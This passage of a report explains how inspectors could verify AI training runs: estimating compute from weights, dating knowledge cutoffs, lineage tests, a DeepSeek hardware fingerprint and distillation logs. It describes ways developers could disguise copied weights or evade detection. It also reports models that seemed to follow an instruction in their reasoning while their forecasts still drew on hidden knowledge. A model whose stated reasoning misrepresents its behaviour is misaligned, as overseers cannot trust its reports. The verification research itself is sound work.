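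*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) proposed a more direct gauge. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model slightly worse. The researchers tested more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints of Pythia models and found that those trained on more text suffered more:

added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 ÷ (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where P is the number of bits per weight. For Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits, the formula gives an added loss of about 0.17. An error of 10 percent in measuring it would change the inferred D by only about 20 percent, so on paper this gauge is much better than the Chinchilla formula.

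Later experiments undermine the earlier result. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured the damage from quantisation throughout the training of a model called SmolLM3. After an early rise, the damage stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then jumped when the developer lowered the learning rate near the end. They also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all finished with similar damage. They think the earlier result mostly reflected how the learning rate had changed during training. A developer could therefore change this measurement by choosing a different learning-rate schedule, or by averaging several copies of the model, which also reduces the damage.

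As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that reliably estimates how many tokens a large language model was trained on from its weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes recent attempts to have language models read raw weights, but the most successful example it cites involves small models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates the computation behind many released models using figures from their documentation.

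### Recovering the training text

An inspector who could reconstruct the training text could easily count its tokens. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried a limited version of this reconstruction in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They took a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on specialised text, and searched a large public collection for passages that would move the first set of weights towards the second.

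Researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 news items to sort news into four categories, then used the model's weights to select 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80 percent of news items correctly, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real training data. In another test, they fine-tuned a version of Llama with 3 billion weights on web pages. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.3 after training on random passages, 2.3 after training on selected ones and 2.0 after training on the real data.

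The selected passages worked well as a substitute for the real data, but they did not show what data the developer had used. In the web-page test, they shared no more vocabulary with the real data than random passages did. The researchers also chose how many passages to select and assumed they knew the number of training steps, which an inspector trying to measure a run would need to find out.

Other researchers have reconstructed some of the training pictures from the weights of image networks. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) finds that this works better when a network has many weights for each training example. The weights act like equations and the pictures like the unknowns, so more weights narrow down the answer. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens for every weight, so a full reconstruction looks hopeless. An inspector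 can still get a large model to repeat some passages it has memorised, but these don't show how much other text it was trained on.

### Computation that the final weights miss

Even an exact value of D would give only the computation that directly shaped the final weights. It would miss failed runs and abandoned versions, which leave no mark on those weights. Some developers also train several copies of a model and average their weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues explain that the developer of the larger OLMo 2 models did this at the end of training, using a different arrangement of high-quality text for each copy, and released the average. The released file has the same number of weights as one copy, although the computation for all the copies went into it.

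In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts also takes computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per weight to generate each token and the usual 6 to learn from it. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the developer uses every attempt, and for more than half only if the developer discards more than two thirds of them. If the developer keeps one in ten, generation accounts for 77 percent, and the discarded attempts have no direct effect on the weights. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than learning does, so its share of the chip-hours is usually higher.

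The same problem arises when a developer uses a model to write training text. Erben and colleagues give two examples, in which the developer keeps the best of 10 answers or the best of 100. If the generating model is as large as the one in training, generating the answers takes about 3 times as much computation as training once on the selected ones when there are 10 to choose from, and 33 times as much when there are 100. Developers can also store such text and reuse it for other models. The public dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models, and many of their makers have not disclosed how much computation they used.

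Distillation can hide even more. In this method, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) sets out the full cost of a run as

total FLOP = 6 × Nₛ × D + 2 × Nₜ × D + 2 × Nₛ × G,

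where Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and G is the number of tokens processed while the student generates its own attempts. Suppose a student with 8 billion weights trains on 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B, as the teacher, processes every one of them. The student generates nothing, so the last term is zero. The first term comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the second to 1.2 × 10²⁵, about 17 times as much. Training the teacher had already taken another 3.8 × 10²⁵. An inspector who somehow knew both the student's size and its exact token count would still calculate only 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, unless a test of the model's lineage revealed the teacher.

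## When a model was trained and what it was built from

A model's weights are poor evidence of how much computation produced them, but better evidence of when the model was trained and which earlier model the developer started from. Weights stop changing when training stops, so an inspector can't date them the way a nuclear test is dated, from the changing ratio between two forms of xenon. The inspector has to date the model by what it learned, much as a historian dates a letter by the events it mentions.

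### How to measure a knowledge cutoff

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. An inspector checks this date by testing the model on material from successive months and looking for the month when its performance changes sharply.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses dated texts to estimate a model's "effective cutoff". The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well a model predicted the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average error is the effective cutoff, because a model is best at predicting the version closest to the one it trained on. For news, the researchers used 500 New York Times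 articles from each month and looked for the point where the error began to rise.

Three families of models trained on a public dataset called the Pile had the lowest error on versions of Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models were best at predicting versions from around 2019, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced this mismatch to outdated copies of Wikipedia articles in the web pages used for training. A new crawl of the web picks up many old pages, and software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly. One of the Falcon models had no pages from wikipedia.org in its training data, but it still showed an effective cutoff for Wikipedia because other websites republish the articles.

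This method requires the probabilities a model gives to each token, which many companies don't reveal. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead in *LLMLagBench*. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 whose answers would have been hard to predict before the event. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second language model grades each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. A statistical method then divides the grades, ordered by the date of the event, into periods with a steady average. A sudden drop from one period to the next marks a possible cutoff.

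| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

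Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was two years earlier than the measured cutoff. The developer's date can also be misleading, since this model's average grade fell from 0.72 to 0.19 almost a year before the cutoff OpenAI states.

Some models show more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have trained the model first on text up to early 2023 and later on a smaller amount of newer text. But more than a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023, so the first drop more likely comes from the questions, or from web text available to everyone, than from any one company's training schedule.

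Many companies train their models to decline questions about recent events, so a model may refuse to answer about a month that its training text covered. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95 percent of the questions after its last drop. An inspector who has the weights can avoid this problem by measuring prediction errors, as Cheng and colleagues did.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured cutoffs as part of an audit of 15 models. Jia gave each model a date and asked which way the market moved afterwards, 20 times for each month. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model's rate of recalling outcomes is above a low threshold. Three small models were guessing, which left 12 with usable cutoffs, ranging from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the 12 had an official cutoff. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for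 one and a month later for one. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training text probably has little coverage of the last months before a cutoff.

The two question-based methods agree fairly well on the models they both cover. Both place the end of Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge around the middle of 2024, more than half a year before Google's date. For Llama 3.1 70B, Jia's result matches Meta's date, and Pęzik and colleagues' result is three months earlier.

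For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the measured date is later than the documentation suggests. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RE-SEARCH* that DeepSeek's public summary dates the collection of some training data to no later than about May 2025, whereas Jia's audit found a cutoff of July 2025. This doesn't show that DeepSeek misreported anything, because the statement covers only some of the data. The two-month difference could also come from the choice of audit settings. When Jia made the models' answers less random, one model's cutoff moved by four months, and using a different threshold moved another's by up to nine.

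### What a cutoff proves about the date of training

If a model gives the right answer about an event that nobody could have predicted, its training continued after that event. A few right answers are not enough to show this, because some are lucky guesses or grading errors. Pęzik and colleagues examined one model that received full marks for these reasons on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. An inspector would therefore want many right answers about the same period, preferably to questions with many possible answers, such as the exact date of a death.

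The cutoff gives only the earliest date at which training could have ended. A developer can start a run today using text from 2022, and researchers already deliberately train models on old text to test financial forecasts fairly. The latest possible date has to come from other evidence, such as when the developer released the weights. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B on 5 August 2025, 23 months after its measured cutoff. Without further evidence, training could have ended at any time in that period, which is long enough for nine consecutive runs the length of Llama 3.1 405B's.

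The xenon from North Korea's 2013 test gave the opposite limit, the latest possible date, because it showed that fission had occurred more than 50 days before the detection.

The cutoff also doesn't show which part of the training was recent. Suppose a treaty bans runs above a certain size from 1 January 2027, and an inspector finds a model that can describe events from March 2027. The developer could have finished the large run in 2026 and added the newer facts in a short, lawful round of further training. The inspector would need a log or a checkpoint to rule that out.

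A developer that wanted a model to appear older could remove recent text from the training data, but this would make the model less useful. Telling the model to ignore recent events works badly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes models that were told to make forecasts as if they knew nothing about events after a given date. The models appeared to follow the instruction in their written reasoning, but the accuracy of their forecasts still reflected the later knowledge. An inspector could use similar forecasting questions to check a model whose direct answers suggest an implausibly early cutoff.

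### A faint record of the order of the data

A language model's memory of each passage fades as training continues, as in Choi and colleagues' test of training transcripts. The finished model therefore retains more of the later text, and its weights carry a faint record of the order of the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names this effect after the palimpsest, a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written on again, leaving traces of the earlier text.

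The researchers use this record to test whether one developer built a model on another developer's model. They take passages from the original model's training data, note each one's place in the training order, and measure the probability the suspect model gives it. They then calculate the rank correlation between position and probability, which is 1 if later passages always get higher probabilities and close to 0 if order makes no difference.

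Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, and this makes the chance of a false alarm exactly calculable. An unrelated model could match the random order only by luck. An analyst can reshuffle the order many times and count how often a random order fits the suspect model at least as well as the real one. That share is the p-value. It is valid whatever the texts contain, even if both developers used the same texts. In practice the researchers use a formula that gives the same answer without any reshuffling:

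t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²)),

where r is the correlation, n is the number of passages, and a standard table converts t into the p-value. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great deal of text. With a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 315,000 passages to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸, which means that an unrelated model would do as well once in 100 million tests. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and the researchers correct for this by comparing the suspect with a model they know to be unrelated. The correction cuts the number of passages needed by about a factor of ten.

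Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with published training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three Pythia versions with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original models. A developer could evade the test with this kind of fine-tuning, but it would damage the model.

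The test also exposed an error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. Its makers say it was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but the order of the data indicated that it was trained on the ordinary version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

A model's record of the order of its training data fades slowly. After one OLMo model had gone through its training data once and then through another 544 billion tokens, the order of the first pass was still detectable, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. Tests on another OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ after a further 2.3 trillion tokens, though the researchers needed four times as much text to detect the order.

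The task is much harder if the analyst has only text that the suspect model wrote. One version of the test counts the phrases this text shares with different parts of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the analyst has to repeat the last part of the original training several times with the data in different orders. In experiments on very small models, the second version stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1 percent as many documents as the original run had used.

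All versions of the test need the original order of the data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia pages. Under an agreement that required training transcripts, inspectors would already have the order for declared runs and could test whether a model of unknown origin descends from one of them. They could use the order to date the training only if a log showed when the chips had processed each part of the data.

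### Finding a common ancestor in the weights

An inspector who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two separate runs end with unrelated weights even if they use the same design and data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of its parent.

Whether a model was built from another one affects how much of the computation behind it the developer has to account for to an inspector. A developer might claim that it made a surprisingly capable model just by fine-tuning a public one. If the weights show no relation to that public model, somebody must have carried out another large training run. If they are related, the public model's release date helps to date the fine-tuning, because an outside developer could hardly have started before then.

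A dispute in July 2025 showed that such comparisons can be hard to interpret. An anonymous group calculated the spread of the attention weights in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The results for the two models had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), the group's analysis then disappeared from the web and no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

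Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that anyone can run to compare a published model with another. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It calculates four kinds of evidence, including the spread of the weights in each layer and the similarity of weights at the same positions in both models. A statistical model combines the four into a probability that the models match, and the tool reports a match only at 90 percent or above.

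In tests on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It reported no matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, the highest of which reached 66 percent. With a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 percent, which would be too high to support a charge of treaty violation on this test alone.

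The tool can also estimate the mixing proportions of a merged model, which a developer makes by averaging the weights of several others. Monarch-7B's developers had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the samples. It needs a list of the models that might have been merged, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

A developer can try to disguise a copied language model by changing its weights in ways that do not affect its answers. The developer can reorder the artificial neurons inside each block and, in some designs, multiply the weights going into a neuron and divide those coming out by the same factor. Either change makes a simple comparison of weights unreliable.

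Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying each block's output matrix by its input matrix. Reordering and rescaling cancel out in the product. But the products of unrelated models also resemble one another, because training gives all of them a strong diagonal. The researchers therefore subtract the average diagonal value:

R = M − (t ÷ d) × I,

where M is the product, t is the sum of its diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They compare the remainders R of the two models block by block and average the results into a score. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

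The researchers tested their score on the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Two fine-tuned versions scored 0.995 and 0.996, and CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with similar designs scored no more than 0.0004. When the researchers reordered the neurons in descendants of four well-known models, a simple comparison lost more than 93 percent of its signal, while their score changed by less than one part in ten million.

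A determined developer could still defeat the method. In a test on a small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score to the detection threshold with a 1.5 percent loss in performance. Getting it reliably below the threshold led to a 12 percent loss. Someone hiding a serious violation might accept either loss. The method also works only when the two models have the same number of layers and the same width.

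Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a cruder measure that can compare models of different sizes. They calculate the overall size of the weights in each layer of each model, stretch the two profiles to the same length, and correlate them. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, those with a common parent scored close to 1 and independently trained ones scored lowest. Models of different sizes from the same series fell in between, although they share no weights. The profile therefore seems to reflect a company's training methods, and could give a hint about who made an anonymous model.

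Chen and colleagues tested a measure much like the one the anonymous group had used in the Pangu dispute. Its scores for independently trained models overlapped with its scores for models from the same series, and no models in either group had weights in common. A high correlation on that measure is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it first appears.

### Telling the parent from the child

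Most of these comparisons give the same score in either direction, so they can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model, the "witness", from the same family.

Suppose two developers each fine-tune the same parent model on different data. If every weight is one coordinate, each model is a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and fine-tuning moves that point. The two children will usually move away from the parent in almost unrelated directions, at about 90 degrees to each other. From either child, the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction, so the angle there is narrower, and it is 45 degrees if both children moved the same distance. To determine which of two models is the parent of the other, an analyst compares the angles at those two points and identifies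 the model with the wider angle as the parent.

In general, if r is the cosine of the angle at the parent, the cosine at the child is

(k − r) ÷ √(k² + 1 − 2kr),

where k is the distance the child moved divided by the distance the witness moved. In the example, r is 0 and k is 1, which gives 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees. The method identifies the parent correctly whenever r is less than half of k. It can fail if the child barely differs from its parent, or if the witness's developer fine-tuned it in nearly the same way.

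Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3 percent of decisions. A variant that compares only the strongest directions of change found the original model in all 16 families. In five cases where a developer had fine-tuned a model several times in succession, the method also recovered the order of the steps. The researchers took the true relationships from developers' own descriptions on the website Hugging Face, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in those descriptions.

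### Why distilled models escape

None of these weight comparisons can reveal the teacher of a distilled model. The student usually starts from its own random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers, so it inherits none of the teacher's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than independently trained models, even though distillation had made their answers more like the teachers'. Bin Adil and Aamir state the same limit for their tool.

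If a developer starts with a public model and then trains it on the answers of a secret one, a lineage test of the weights will identify only the public model. In the earlier example of a student with 8 billion weights taught by Llama 3.1 405B, the test would miss most of the computation behind the student. Evidence of distillation has to come from other sources, such as the access logs of the company that runs the teacher.

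### How well the signals survive changes to the model

Developers routinely alter finished models by fine-tuning them, pruning them (setting many of the weights to zero) or quantising them. The table gives results from the researchers' own tests.

| Signal | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff (Jia) | Quantised to 4 bits | Moved by no more than a month |
| Data order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Fine-tuned | p-value at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six of over 40 models |
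| Score from block products (Thakur and Khoury) | Fine-tuned briefly | 0.980 |
| Same | Pruned by 70 percent | 0.855 |
| Same | Quantised to 6 or 8 bits | 0.999 |
| Similarity of sampled weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Quantised to about 4 bits | 0.998 |
| Layer-size profile (Chen and colleagues) | Fine-tuned | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Thakur and Khoury obtained the three scores in the table with small models of about 30 million weights. Unrelated pairs of these models scored at most 0.004. In another set of small networks, pruning 85 percent of the weights lowered the score to 0.58, while the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.20. Pruning narrowed the margin but didn't hide the relationship. Li and colleagues report that their parent-and-child test withstands pruning and added noise, especially the variant that uses only the strongest directions.

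Extended training does more damage than compression, as CodeLlama's score of 0.336 shows. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't read weights compressed into certain 4-bit formats, so it gives no verdict on them. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 to 48 layers.

Chen and colleagues designed a second metric to be sensitive to fine-tuning. It compares the main directions in two models' weight matrices and measures how far the worst-aligned ones have turned. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on increasing shares of the public Alpaca dataset. The new model scored 0.976 against its parent after training on 10 percent of the dataset, and 0.889 after training on all of it. Meta's fine-tuned version scored 0.814. An inspector could use the score as a rough sign of how much further training a model has had, but it also depends on the training method, so it can't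 be converted into a number of FLOP.

### Specificity, persistence and access

Lineage tests can be far more specific than xenon detection, because xenon also has civilian sources. Two independently trained models are unlikely to end up with nearly identical weights, and a match can identify one particular ancestor. But a match is evidence only of ancestry and doesn't show that the later training exceeded a limit.

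Unlike radioxenon, the evidence in a model file doesn't decay. An inspector who obtains the file ten years after the run can still apply all of these tests. The developer can destroy the evidence by deleting every copy of the file, but would then lose the model too.

The main weakness of these tests is that an inspector needs access to the model, because weights don't drift across borders as xenon does. If the developer offers the model to the public, an inspector can measure its knowledge cutoff by asking it questions. Jia's full audit cost between $19 and $30 for two mid-priced commercial models. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can also work through a public service, even one that returns only text, if the inspector has the original order of the training data. The other tests need the weights.

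Lineage tests also require reference models to compare against. Bin Adil and Aamir's collection covers 37 base models, nearly all of which anyone can download. A model trained from scratch or built on a company's unpublished weights would match none of them. The lack of a match would suggest a large training run that the collection doesn't cover, though the inspector would first have to rule out a disguised copy of one it does.

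## Finished runs that nobody declared

On 23 February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American export rules keep out of China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected the company to remove technical signs of American hardware. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

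The DeepSeek dispute is the closest real case to an undeclared run. A foreign government accused the company of training it had not acknowledged, and outsiders then looked for evidence. However, no treaty limited DeepSeek's training, and the dispute is about which chips the company used, not how much it computed.

### What became public about DeepSeek

The Information had made the same allegation before the official did, citing unnamed sources, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The sources said that the chips first went into data centres in countries that allow their sale, and that after server companies had inspected the equipment, someone took it apart and shipped it to China. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the report described thousands of chips, and Nvidia replied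 that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and found it far-fetched. DeepSeek did not comment. The official may have relied on the same people as The Information, so the later account doesn't necessarily confirm the earlier one.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, described records that Congress had obtained from Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support, which Moolenaar says helped it get more performance from its older H800 chips. The records concern R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. They show that a supplier's files can describe a foreign developer's work, and that a legislature can get them without the developer's help.

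DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions in February either. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised export controls and the politicisation of trade, but in the statement Reuters quotes it did not say whether DeepSeek had the chips.

DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April 2026 in a smaller version, Flash, and a larger one, Pro. Jia measured V4-Flash's knowledge cutoff as July 2025, so its training ended in the nine months before its release. That timing is consistent with the smuggling report, but also with training on any other chips. DeepSeek had disclosed that it trained the previous model, V3, on 2,048 H800s. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* lists no such disclosure for V4.

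### A trace of the chip in the weights

Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published the strongest public evidence on 12 November 2026, based on weights DeepSeek had released.

Before training begins, software generates the model's random starting weights from a seed. The chip divides this work among many parallel threads, with positions assigned to them in rotation. With ten threads, the first one fills positions 1, 11 and 21, and with twelve, it fills positions 1, 13 and 25. The same seed therefore arranges the numbers differently on chips with different thread counts. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), each processor core contributes 2,048 threads, so Nvidia's older Hopper chips, with 132 cores, use 270,336. Blackwell chips have two layouts, one with 148 cores and 303,104 threads and the other with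 152 cores and 311,296 threads.

Training then changes most of the weights, but those for tokens that never occur in the training text keep almost exactly their starting values. The other weights retain a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces of the starting values, then tested it on weights they had left out of the search.

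With so many combinations, some will match by luck. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The best matches for the six models it attributes to Blackwells were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had named it. V3 matched Hopper chips, as DeepSeek had said. V4-Flash matched the 148-core Blackwells, and V4-Pro matched the 152-core ones.

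The main alternative is an AMD chip, also restricted, that an operator can configure to use the same number of cores. The two companies' chips sometimes give slightly different results for one calculation. In V4-Flash the researchers found 377 values where the results differed, and the released weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 and AMD's in none. They could not exclude AMD for V4-Pro, but consider it very unlikely because someone would have had to configure a whole cluster unusually. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American hardware, but this one remained in the released weights.

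Creating the starting values takes very little computation, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on others, so the match supports the claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells but doesn't prove it. The match also can't be used to estimate the size of the run. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500, and that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. It calculated them from the models' active weights and training tokens, an assumed utilisation of 35 percent and an assumed length of run. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the number DeepSeek disclosed.

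The weights also don't show where the chips were, which could decide whether anyone broke the law. China Money Network quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who explains that a customer in Shenzhen could log in to chips in Malaysia without breaching the export rules. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a further worry, that Chinese companies had acquired the chips through subsidiaries abroad. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that Washington announced rules against remote use only on 16 November 2026. The pattern in V4 is therefore compatible with both smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia and rented ones in Malaysia, and nobody has published evidence that would decide between them.

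Like radioxenon, this trace is unintentional. But developers now know about it and can probably avoid leaving it in future, so it may be most useful for models that are already public.

### Records kept by a rival

The official also told Reuters that DeepSeek's new model had probably learned from the answers of American models. A lineage test can't identify the teacher of a distilled model, but the company that runs the teacher has a request log that the student's developer can't delete.

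In a memo to the House China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that employees had also written code to collect answers automatically. Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the same committee in April mentioned similar accusations by Google and xAI.

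Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) has the most detail. It reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and what other firms had seen on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers.

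Anthropic noticed MiniMax's requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared their timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its launch. Anthropic could tell from the log who was preparing a model, and which skills they wanted it to have, while the work was still going on.

An access log shows far less about the size of a run. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 26 billion, less than 0.2 percent of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek would have collected 300 million. A small amount of such text can improve a model considerably, because developers use it to teach specific skills. But the log doesn't show how often a developer trained on the answers, or what else went into the model.

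In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar accusations against the three companies Anthropic had accused and three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It refers to billions of tokens and says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July. If the claim is right, it dates the last part of K3's training to within a few weeks, which a knowledge cutoff could hardly do.

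The advisory's dates are not all reliable, however. It says that DeepSeek drew on several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which without the underlying logs.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) also object that the advisory provided no evidence. The objection has some merit because, although the advisory names companies, models and periods, a sceptical government would want to examine the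 logs, which belong to competitors of the accused. Anthropic also openly supports export controls. A company could reduce this doubt by regularly depositing hashes of its logs with a neutral party.

### If the developer never releases the model

Researchers could examine V4 only because DeepSeek had published its weights. A government that trained a model for its armed forces, or to speed up its own AI research, would have no reason to publish anything, and the remaining evidence would be much harder to obtain.

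| Trace | Who could get it without the developer's help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Anyone who buys satellite images | Doesn't show what the chips did, or whether they ran |
| Electricity readings | The power company, its government or a spy | Usually too coarse to identify training |
| Records of chip sales | Manufacturers, customs and intelligence agencies | Lose track of resold and smuggled chips |
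| Requests to foreign models | The companies that run those models | Absent if the developer uses only its own models |
| Logs, checkpoints and weights | An insider or an intruder | The developer can encrypt them all and delete the logs |
| What employees know | Anyone they are willing to tell | Speaking may be very dangerous for them |

Inspection records would help only if the developer had used registered chips. A foreign government would probably have to start with an unexplained building or a gap in the chip records, then look for an informant or ask for an inspection. If the developer's own government ran the project, it could also control the power company and the customs office.

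### How large a secret project could be

Researchers at MIRI have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of superhuman AI. States would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether a state could evade this rule by spreading a run over many small sites. Its author simulated such runs by extrapolating from published experiments and concluded that the rule should limit memory as well as speed.

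The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes per site, the memory of 16 H100s. A full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B is nearly four times as large, so several sites would have to share each copy of a model that size. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. The cheating state would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one.

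MIRI expects three measures to expose such a project. States would find and register most existing chips when the agreement began, which would leave few to hide. The agreement would reward and protect informants. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. MIRI calls it highly unlikely that the project would stay secret, but gives no probability.

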